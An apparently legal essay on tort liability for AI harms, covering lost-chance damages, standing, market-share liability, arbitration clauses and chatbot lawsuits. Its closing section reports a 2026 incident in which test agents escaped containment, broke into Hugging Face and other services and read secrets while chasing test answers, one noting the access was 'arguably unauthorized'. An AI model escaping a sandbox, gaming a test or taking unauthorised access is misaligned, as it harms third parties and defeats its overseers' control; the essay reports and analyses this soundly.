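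American law is almost the reverse, because the states that now accept the lost-chance doctrine mostly confine it to medical malpractice. Even for lawyers' mistakes, support in the cases is limited, according to a draft Restatement that Pressman quotes. American courts did once follow *Chaplin*. In a 1917 case against a railway, a Texas court wrote that a competitor's chance of a prize can have value and that anyone who wrongfully destroys it should pay.

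French courts compensate *perte de chance*, the loss of a chance, in both fields. In the nineteenth century they applied the doctrine to lost chances of winning a lawsuit, and in the 1960s they extended it to medicine. The chance must be real, and the award must be a fraction of the full loss, even if the claimant would probably have succeeded.

Where a user lives could therefore matter a lot. English law is more favourable to claimants on causation when a chatbot causes someone to lose a grant, a job or a contract, and these are more typical AI harms than a missed tumour. If a chatbot tells someone that a cancerous lump is harmless, the law may be more favourable in an American state that accepts the loss-of-chance doctrine, but only if the state's courts treat the claim like one for medical malpractice. One reason courts give for confining the doctrine to medicine is that doctors undertake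 to give patients the best possible odds. A company that sells a health assistant arguably undertakes something similar, but this is harder to say of a company whose general-purpose chatbot happens to answer a medical question.

Automation could also blur the distinction in English law between a hypothetical decision and a fact that already existed. If a lender approves loans by a fixed formula, a court could run the claimant's corrected application through the formula and see the result, so it would have no chance to value.

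### Two ways to calculate the damages

Courts that award partial damages have to decide what fraction of full damages to award. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, uses an example to compare two methods. A doctor's delay raises a patient's risk of death from 30 percent to 45 percent, the patient dies, and full damages would be $1 million.

Almost all courts use subtraction. The doctor added 15 percentage points of risk, so they award 15 percent of full damages, or $150,000. Simons prefers the ratio method, which divides the added risk by the total risk. Fifteen divided by 45 is one third, so the family would get $333,333. In general, if the risk is *B* with careful treatment and a higher *C* with careless treatment, subtraction awards a fraction *C* − *B* of the full loss and the ratio method awards (*C* − *B*)/*C*.

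Of 100 such patients, 45 would die, 30 of them regardless of the delay and 15 because of it, so the doctor would have caused $15 million of harm. Under the ratio method, the 45 families would receive $333,333 each, or $15 million in total. Under subtraction, they would receive $150,000 each, or $6.75 million in total. Subtraction would produce the right total only if the 55 survivors were also paid $150,000 each.

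Subtraction makes sense if the injury is the lost chance, because all 100 patients lost 15 percentage points. But if the injury is the death, the ratio makes sense, because one third is the probability that the delay caused this particular death. The ratio method is therefore a form of proportional liability, in which the defendant pays each victim the full loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant's wrong caused it.

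When carelessness removes the whole chance, *C* is 100 percent and the two methods give the same result. Otherwise the ratio gives higher damages. In *Herskovits*, subtraction gives 14 percent of full damages and the ratio gives 19 percent. Simons found no decision that explicitly compared the two methods, and suspects that judges use subtraction partly because it is simple and they have not considered the alternative. The draft Restatement adopts subtraction because it fits how courts have understood the injury, but does not decide which side has the better argument.

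### A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline

Suppose a chatbot tells a researcher that applications for a $50,000 grant close on 30 June, but the deadline is 15 June. She applies too late. The funder accepts 30 percent of applications, and hers is about average.

The mistake raised her risk of getting no grant from 70 to 100 percent. Like the student, she recovers nothing under the balance of probabilities standard. Both partial methods give her 30 percent of $50,000, or $15,000.

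The methods give different results if the chatbot only worsens her odds. For example, it might give her the right date but bad budget advice that cuts her chance from 30 percent to 10 percent, and the funder turns her down. The results differ much more when the original risk was small. Suppose a tax assistant's careless advice raises a user's risk of a $50,000 penalty from 2 percent to 3 percent, and the user has to pay it.

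| Method | Wrong deadline (risk rises from 70% to 100%) | Bad budget advice (70% to 90%) | Bad tax advice (2% to 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Subtraction | $15,000 | $10,000 | $500 |
| Ratio | $15,000 | $11,111 | $16,667 |

The choice of method matters a great deal for AI systems that slightly raise a rare risk for many people. In the tax example, one in three of the users who pay a penalty would have avoided it with careful advice, but under subtraction the company pays each penalised user only 1 percent of the loss.

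Because the researcher's loss is purely economic, she must establish a duty of care before any of these figures matters. The claimants in the English cases had little trouble with this, since Allied Maples and Perry were suing their own solicitors and the contestant had a contract with the theatre manager. The researcher has a fair case that the funder owed her a duty if she asked the chatbot on the funder's website, but a much weaker case against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. Without a duty she gets nothing, however good her chances were. Courts scale damages to the strength of a lost chance, but they do not discount them for doubt about whether a duty existed.

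If there was a duty, an English court would next ask whether she would have applied on time had she known the right date. She must prove this on the balance of probabilities, and a finished draft from early June in her chat history would help. Because the funder is a third party, the court would value her lost chance of being funded and award about $15,000. In most American states she would probably recover nothing in negligence, because her claim is not medical.

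### Pressman's proposal

Pressman would award partial damages for uncertain causation throughout tort law. The first part of the proposal, expansion, would extend the lost-chance doctrine from medicine to every other kind of tort, which would help claimants who now get nothing. The second part, symmetry, would also give partial damages to claimants who now recover in full because they can prove causation on the balance of probabilities. Pressman uses the ratio method for both. If carelessness raises the risk of a $200 loss from 2 percent to 10 percent and the loss occurs, the claimant would get $160 instead of $200, because there is an 80 percent probability that the carelessness was the cause.

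Pressman's argument starts from the courts' failure to justify limiting the doctrine to medicine. The Massachusetts court in *Matsuyama* reasoned that medicine has good statistics, that doctors have a special duty to improve their patients' odds, and that many patients are already more likely than not to do badly when they first see a doctor. Pressman replies that some other fields also have good statistics, whose quality a court can check case by case, and that other duties of care exist to improve people's odds of avoiding harm. The problem is common outside medicine if one counts cases in which carelessness raises a small risk without doubling it. For example, if a pesticide raises the risk of cancer from 1 percent to 1.8 percent, an exposed person who gets cancer recovers nothing under current law, although there is a 44 percent probability that the pesticide caused it.

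Pressman concedes that an all-or-nothing rule can produce the right total if a defendant's cases are spread evenly above and below the 50 percent line, because overpayments and underpayments cancel out. They do not cancel out if nearly all the cases fall on one side. For example, nearly all the users of a chatbot for applicants to competitive grants would have less than a 50 percent chance of winning. Its provider could give any number of wrong deadlines without paying for the lost grants, so it would have less reason to check them.

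### Objections to partial damages

Simons supports partial damages in medical cases but objects to how most courts justify them. These courts define the patient's injury as the lost chance itself, which lets them claim to follow the normal standard of proof. He considers this redefinition artificial and its consequences far-reaching. If a lost chance is an injury, a speeding driver has injured everyone he endangered, even if he hit nobody. The same reasoning would let every user who saw a wrong deadline sue, including those who noticed the mistake and applied on time.

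In *Gregg*, the claimant sought damages for a reduced chance of surviving ten years, but he was still alive when the Lords ruled, about ten years after the misdiagnosis. Damages for the lost chance would have paid him for an early death that had not happened.

Pressman's version avoids both problems because it does not change the definition of injury. The claimant must actually have suffered the harm, and the percentage is the probability that the defendant caused it. The researcher could sue because she did not get the grant, but a user who applied on time could not. However, this version has to abandon the balance of probabilities as the test of causation, which many judges would find harder to accept than a new kind of injury.

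Symmetry has a more obvious drawback, because it would reduce the damages of people who now win. If the researcher had lost a 60 percent chance of the grant, the all-or-nothing rule would give her $50,000 and Symmetry would give her $30,000. The heart patient's family would get between 50 and 57 percent of what they can now recover. Baroness Hale, one of the majority in *Gregg*, similarly worried that if claimants could recover for a 30 percent chance, defendants would ask to pay only 70 percent when the probability was 70 percent, and routine injury claims would become more complicated.

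Pressman accepts the cuts as the fair counterpart of Expansion, but found only one court that had explicitly adopted Symmetry. That court, in New Jersey in 1990, limited it to medical cases. The cuts would change less for lost commercial chances in England, where courts already discount a better-than-even chance when the outcome depends on a third party. The researcher with a 60 percent chance would get about $30,000 there anyway.

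The quality of the statistics is the hardest problem for AI cases. Gentry warns that average rates hide differences between people. A funder may accept 30 percent of applications overall, but 60 percent of those from established researchers and 10 percent of those from beginners. If a court used the average rate, an established researcher and a beginner who each lost the chance of a $50,000 grant would both receive $15,000, although their chances were worth $30,000 and $5,000 respectively. Simons adds that outside medicine there is often no reliable figure. If a shop waxes its floor too heavily and a customer slips, probably no study shows how much the extra wax raised the risk. Simons expects that awarding partial damages in every uncertain case would burden courts with expensive inquiries that often produced the wrong answer.

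Pressman's answer is to let judges reject percentages that are too speculative, as they already do with speculative claims about the size of a loss, and fall back on the balance of probabilities. This is sensible, but the reform would then help AI users mainly where somebody keeps good records of outcomes, as grant funders, lenders and insurers often do. A developer can add some evidence by asking its model the same question thousands of times and counting the wrong answers. That would show how often the model gets the deadline wrong, but not whether the funder would have chosen this applicant. When a chatbot talks someone out of starting a business or taking a job abroad, there may be no usable figure for what she lost, and the all-or-nothing rule would still apply.

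## Court decisions on bare risk, uncertain causes and small losses

In most lost-chance cases the deadline has passed or the disease has developed before the claimant sues. A person who only faces a risk has a weaker case, and in American federal courts she may be unable to claim damages.

### Risk that has not yet caused harm

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed him as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had checked only first and last names against the list. It had put similar alerts in the files of 8,185 people, who sued together under a federal credit reporting statute. But during the months at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to lenders and other businesses.

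In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), consumers sued over alerts in their credit files that wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to businesses had standing, the right to bring a claim in court, to seek damages for the alerts. The other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm. Justice Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. A federal court can still order a defendant to stop if future harm is imminent and substantial, but a plaintiff seeking damages must show that the risk has already caused her some separate harm.

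Suppose an AI screening tool wrongly marks 100,000 people as likely to miss their rent, and landlords have so far asked about 5,000 of them. The other 95,000 could not get damages in a federal court, however careless the developer was. Justice Thomas predicted in dissent that such cases would move to state courts, which set their own rules on standing.

States disagree about whether someone who exposes people to a danger must pay for the medical tests they need as a result. Healthy smokers in Massachusetts and New York brought almost identical claims asking Philip Morris to pay for chest scans. They were at least 50 and had smoked the equivalent of a pack of Marlboros a day for 20 years. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the claim in *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009). New York's highest court refused it in *Caronia v. Philip Morris* (2013), partly because paying healthy people could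 use up money that sick people would need.

The closest AI equivalent is the cost of finding out what an agent did. If an agent breaks into a clinic's records, the clinic must pay investigators even if they find that the agent copied nothing. That bill is a present loss, though purely economic. Patients who pay for credit monitoring just in case may also lack standing to sue, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that people cannot create standing by spending money to protect themselves from a speculative harm.

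### The suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court over a risk to everyone. The nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

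Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It begins with incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes leaders of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

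The nonprofits object to five practices, listed in the blog Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Two are developing AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

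This approach avoids some of the usual obstacles. *TransUnion* does not bind a state court, and because the nonprofits want an order rather than damages, the court does not have to put a monetary value on the risk. But California voters narrowed the statute in 2004. Private claimants, including groups that want to prevent the destruction of humanity, must now show that the unfair practice cost them money or property.

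The California Supreme Court made this easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the court held that diverting resources in this way can count as lost money or property. The nonprofits would have to show a similar diversion, not counting the cost of the lawsuit itself.

They would then need a judge willing to halt much of an industry over a harm that may never happen. *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975) gives them some hope. A mining company was dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. A federal appeals court could not say that harm was more likely than not, but it still required the company to stop, under a statute about pollution that endangers health. It gave the company a reasonable time to do so because closing the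 plant at once would have put more than 3,000 people out of work. A judge who took the same approach to AI would probably restrict particular practices, such as deploying agents that break into other people's systems, before freezing all development.

As of 13 November 2026, no court had ruled on any of the allegations and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny.

State attorneys general can usually enforce consumer protection laws without having lost anything. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Such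 an order would target misalignment much more directly than damages for individual losses do.

Claims Journal also reports that, after Florida filed its motion in September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause fits the idea that the threat of a court order deters. But OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment, so it is unclear how much the motion contributed.

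### Harm from an unknown source

Judith Sindell had a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages and that her mother had taken while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. Over many cases, a company that had sold 20 percent of the DES would pay for about 20 percent of the harm, roughly the share it had caused.

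English courts have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases. Mesothelioma is a cancer that can appear decades after someone breathes in asbestos, and doctors cannot tell which exposure caused it. The workers in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002) had breathed in asbestos dust at more than one workplace. Under the normal rule, each employer could blame the others, and the workers would recover nothing. The House of Lords held that carelessly increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable for the whole loss.

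In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), where the worker had been self-employed during some of the exposure, the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the total risk. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma within three months, but the *Barker* rule still applies to other diseases within the *Fairchild* exception.

A chatbot user normally knows which chatbot she asked, but a third-party victim is less likely to know which model was involved. A shop owner might follow an unsigned online tax guide that any of several models could have written, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a model's involvement is harder to prove if people can download it than if it runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can log its use. The causation rule therefore gives developers a reason to make models downloadable,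 which is the riskier form of release.

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that market-share liability would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their systems are similar. It could also encourage developers to track the systems they release. But Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine beyond cases about the drug DES, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

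AI models that can all make the same mistake may not be equally likely to make it. Suppose the shop owner loses $10,000 and any of three models could have written the guide. The largest developer's model gets this tax question wrong 1 percent of the time, and the smallest developer's model 10 percent.

| Model | Market share | Error rate | Payment by market share | Payment by share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
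| A | 50% | 1% | $5,000 | $1,613 |
| B | 30% | 2% | $3,000 | $1,935 |
| C | 20% | 10% | $2,000 | $6,452 |

Under market-share liability, the developer of the most reliable model pays the most. It also has less reason to improve its model, because its competitors pay half the cost of that model's errors. Dividing liability in proportion to the risk each developer created, as in *Barker*, removes both problems. This may be easier for AI than for asbestos, because repeated tests can measure each model's error rate. But developers would have to keep old versions of their models, and the test results could depend on the exact wording of a question that nobody recorded.

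Either rule would also require a duty of care and proof that the developers were careless. If only model C's developer was careless, the other two would owe nothing, and the shop owner would recover $2,000 or $6,452, depending on the rule.

Dividing liability by market share could therefore work when several models have similar error rates and their developers made the same careless mistake, such as training on the same outdated tax tables, which would resemble the DES cases. When error rates differ, courts would do better to divide liability by the risk each model created. Courts have little reason to assume that market share is a good substitute for risk when nobody can measure the error rates.

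### Whether the carelessness made the difference

A victim who knows which model misled her must still connect her loss to what its developer did wrong. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of testing, and its chatbot then gives a user the wrong tax rate, which costs her $6,000. To recover the money, she must prove that the developer was careless, that the chatbot caused the loss, and that the skipped tests would probably have revealed the error and led the developer to fix it or delay the release.

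The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will make it hard to hold AI developers liable, because nobody can trace a wrong answer through a model's inner workings to a missing test. Weil would make developers strictly liable instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole category of reasonable claims. For instance, if a company fails to warn people about a danger, many courts presume they would have heeded a warning.

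One of Ramakrishnan's examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which staff at a naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. She developed a fatal lung disease. The drug might have caused it even at the correct dose, so her family had to show that the excess was the cause. Judge Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. In another case, a ship's captain did not search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide carelessness and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness also helps to establish causation.

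This is a good answer for serious physical injuries, but judges might not be as generous over a $6,000 tax bill. The inference is also doubtful when a careful developer's model would make nearly as many mistakes. If proper testing would have cut wrong answers from 10 in every 1,000 to 8, eight of the ten misled users would have received a wrong answer anyway. Calabresi's approach could let all ten recover in full, while the normal rule would give them nothing.

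In an AI case, unlike the hospital case, an expert can run the missing tests on the same version of the model and see whether they reveal the error. The court would then only have to decide what the company would have done about the error, which it can judge from emails and from how the company treated similar results earlier.

Weil also argues that negligence law cannot deal with harmful behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented. According to Ramakrishnan, the decision to release such a model can be careless, just as a drug company can be liable for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Causation would then be easy to prove, because an unreleased model could not have hurt the victim. But the victim would have to convince the court that the developer should not have released the model at all. A court could plausibly accept this for a model with a known tendency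 to steal or defraud, but is very unlikely to for one that helps millions of people and occasionally misstates a tax rate.

### Losses too small to sue over

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In American class actions for damages, people who fit the class description are normally included unless they opt out, even if they never noticed the loss. A lawyer may take a case that combines a million $2 claims, even if they would turn down a single one.

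Large groups have already used class actions against AI developers. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who claimed it had pirated their work to train Claude. Copyright law helped the authors by setting minimum damages for each work. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a class action that subscribers have proposed over how much use Anthropic's more expensive plans allow. That complaint concerns marketing, and Anthropic made the same promise to every subscriber to a given plan.

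Claims over bad advice are harder to combine into one case. In *Lloyd v. Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without their consent. At the suggested £750 per person, the claim was worth about £3 billion. The UK Supreme Court rejected it because the users had to show what Google had done with each person's data and what damage that had caused.

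Lord Leggatt accepted that one person could claim for everyone if they had all suffered the same loss, for example by paying the same wrongful fee. Customers overcharged $2 each by a shop's pricing software might therefore qualify. But chatbot users ask different questions and do different things with the answers, so their losses may differ. American courts similarly require that, in class actions for damages, the issues class members share outweigh the individual ones.

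A company can also use its contracts to prevent class actions. AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. Their contract required customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of a court. California's courts had refused to enforce most such clauses in consumer contracts when the sums were small. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. Justice Breyer, citing Judge Richard Posner, argued in dissent that almost nobody would sue individually over $30.

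OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, contain a clause of this kind. Users outside Europe agree to individual arbitration and give up class actions, unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. They can still take individual claims to a small claims court. Elsewhere, lawyers have responded to such clauses by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, because companies often pay a fee for each. OpenAI's terms make this less effective by grouping claims when the same lawyers file 25 or more similar ones within 90 days. The arbitration company puts them into batches of up to 50 and charges one set of fees per batch, so a thousand claims would incur 20 sets of fees.

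Arbitration clauses do not always keep users' claims out of court. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft failed to force the users into arbitration, though the judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Liability caps affect larger losses too. OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, set the limit at the greater of $100 and the previous six months' payments. The social network X's 2026 terms include a class action waiver and a cap of $100 per dispute, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

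A customer who has paid $20 a month for a year can recover at most $240 under OpenAI's liability cap and $120 under Anthropic's. If a chatbot's wrong tax advice costs her $6,000, those amounts are 4 percent and 2 percent of her loss. She may recover less, because OpenAI's terms exclude several kinds of loss, including lost profits and lost data, and Anthropic's exclude all damages as far as the law allows. Anthropic also forbids customers to rely on its services for advice about securities and other financial products.

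These limits apply only as far as the law permits. In Britain, a company cannot exclude liability to consumers for death or injury that its negligence causes, but it can limit liability for financial loss if the term is fair. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or for deliberately injuring someone. If a misaligned model deceives a user and the developer was merely careless, the limit could still apply.

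## The AI claims brought so far and the Hugging Face intrusion

Few claims for financial loss from AI have reached a court. In the best-known ones, the court has to decide whether an AI system's words, knowledge and actions count as those of the company behind it, a question that did not arise in the cases about ships and auditors.

### A wrong fare and an imaginary campus

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling because of a relative's death. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, a rule given on another page of its website. Moffatt spent about C$1,640 on flights, and the airline refused to give a partial refund.

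In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It held that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated part of the airline's website as a separate legal entity.

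Few chatbot cases will fit the exception for careless advice as well as Moffatt's did. Moffatt was a customer asking about the airline's own prices, and the loss was easy to calculate. The tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's developer was liable, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

A user of a general-purpose chatbot in China did worse. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that in June 2025 he asked it about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he showed this, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

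The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Neither side appealed. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the decision to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December that its judgment was in effect.

The court ruled that the promise of compensation did not bind the developer, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and the developer had not used it to make one. It also classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. The developer had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. The user had also failed to prove any harm, since the false information had not affected his later decisions.

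Differences in the facts help reconcile the two decisions. Air Canada was describing its own fares, and its customer then paid too much. The Chinese developer could not check every answer about every university, and its user had lost nothing. A student who missed an application deadline because of the developer's chatbot would have had a stronger case on harm, but would still have had to prove fault.

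The Hangzhou court's test for fault deters only weakly. According to CTILS, a general-purpose service must use standard technical measures that make it about as reliable as the market average. A developer that meets the average gains no legal protection by doing better, and the average is low if the whole industry neglects a problem. The court would demand more from services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling, but it did not mention financial advice among them.

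### An insurer's bill for someone else's chatbot

The largest of these claims concerns legal advice, and the plaintiff was not the chatbot's user. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March (Nippon Life, 2026). It had settled Graciela Dela Torre's disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired him and went back to court with ChatGPT's help.

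After a judge refused to reopen her case, she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. The insurer attributes almost 90 motions, notices and other filings to ChatGPT, including one that cited a nonexistent case. It wants $300,000 in compensation for the cost of dealing with the filings, plus $10 million in punitive damages.

The $300,000 is about $3,400 per filing, but each filing probably cost Dela Torre very little to produce. Other defendants may face similar bills. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

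Nippon Life's loss is purely economic and the insurer has no relationship with OpenAI, so a negligence claim would probably fail for lack of a duty. Nippon Life instead accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. Interference with a contract is an intentional wrong, so the economic loss rule does not block that claim. But Nippon Life must prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.

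OpenAI argues that ChatGPT generates text by predicting words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Kalish thinks OpenAI's argument is inconsistent with its praise of ChatGPT as a tool that gives more people access to justice.

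Nippon Life's claim of interference still looks weak. OpenAI certainly knew that people used ChatGPT for legal work, but that does not mean it knew about one settlement in Illinois. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to keep users engaged, which is not the same as wanting Dela Torre to break that settlement. The insurer needs the court to treat what Dela Torre typed into the chat as something OpenAI knew. If the court agrees, developers could face similar claims whenever a user mentions a contract and then breaks it on a chatbot's advice.

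The claim about practising law does not depend on knowledge of the settlement, but Nippon Life relies on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that the state has a separate statute for corporations, which the insurer did not invoke.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon Life's case is really about product design, and that OpenAI should have built a firm boundary between giving legal information and practising law. This describes the failure well, because ChatGPT's errors included encouraging a user's suspicions as well as inventing a citation. But a products liability claim would face the obstacle that Nippon Life has avoided, because products liability generally does not cover a stranger's pure economic loss either.

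OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit, as The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reported in May. The case was still pending on 9 October.

### Suits over injury and death

Claims over physical harm have faced fewer difficulties with the duty of care. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and she sued its developer, Character Technologies, that October. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including those for negligence and defective design. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families without disclosing the terms.

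The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they blame his conversations with ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that he had misused the chatbot. The case had not gone to trial by the end of that year.

Two legal groups then filed seven more suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, with claims including wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A Florida pastor later sued OpenAI, alleging that medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports.

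Because the pastor suffered a physical injury and not just a financial loss, he can concentrate on whether the advice was careless and whether it caused the delay.

### What happened at Hugging Face

None of these cases involves an AI system that attacked a third party on its own initiative. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards it applies to public products for the test, and was supposed to keep the models in an isolated environment.

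Agents running on the models got out, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). They did much of this within 13 hours. They also broke into accounts on other services, four in all, and the technology company Modal Labs said they had reached its systems (Fortune, 2026).

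This was misaligned behaviour rather than an honest mistake, at least by Google DeepMind's definition. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the access was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still needed a solution. OpenAI also found that most of the agents already had the right answer. They continued because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

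The cost to Hugging Face is hard to state in dollars. The company had to contain the intrusion, and a company in its position would normally also pay for an investigation and replace any stolen credentials. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but that figure does not measure the loss. He also asked for complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

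The agents also harmed OpenAI. They read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored in the company's own systems. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs and took the model mainly responsible out of use. Because some of the harm fell on the party best able to prevent it, OpenAI has a reason to improve its containment even if nobody sues. That incentive would be weaker if an agent attacked only outsiders.

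### A negligence claim

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have strong evidence of carelessness. According to Constantin, a team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

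OpenAI could reply that the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. This is unlikely to be a complete defence, because a reasonable company would make sure such a warning reached the people who needed it. OpenAI could also argue, correctly, that nobody can measure dangerous abilities with every safeguard switched on, but that is a reason to isolate the test more strongly.

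Causation should be easier to prove than in most AI cases, because OpenAI has identified its own agents as the intruders. Stopping the tests in June until the isolation was secure would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI might still get the damages reduced if Hugging Face was careless about its own security.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. This concern is serious when an agent gives no warning, but it matters less here because there were warnings OpenAI could have acted on.

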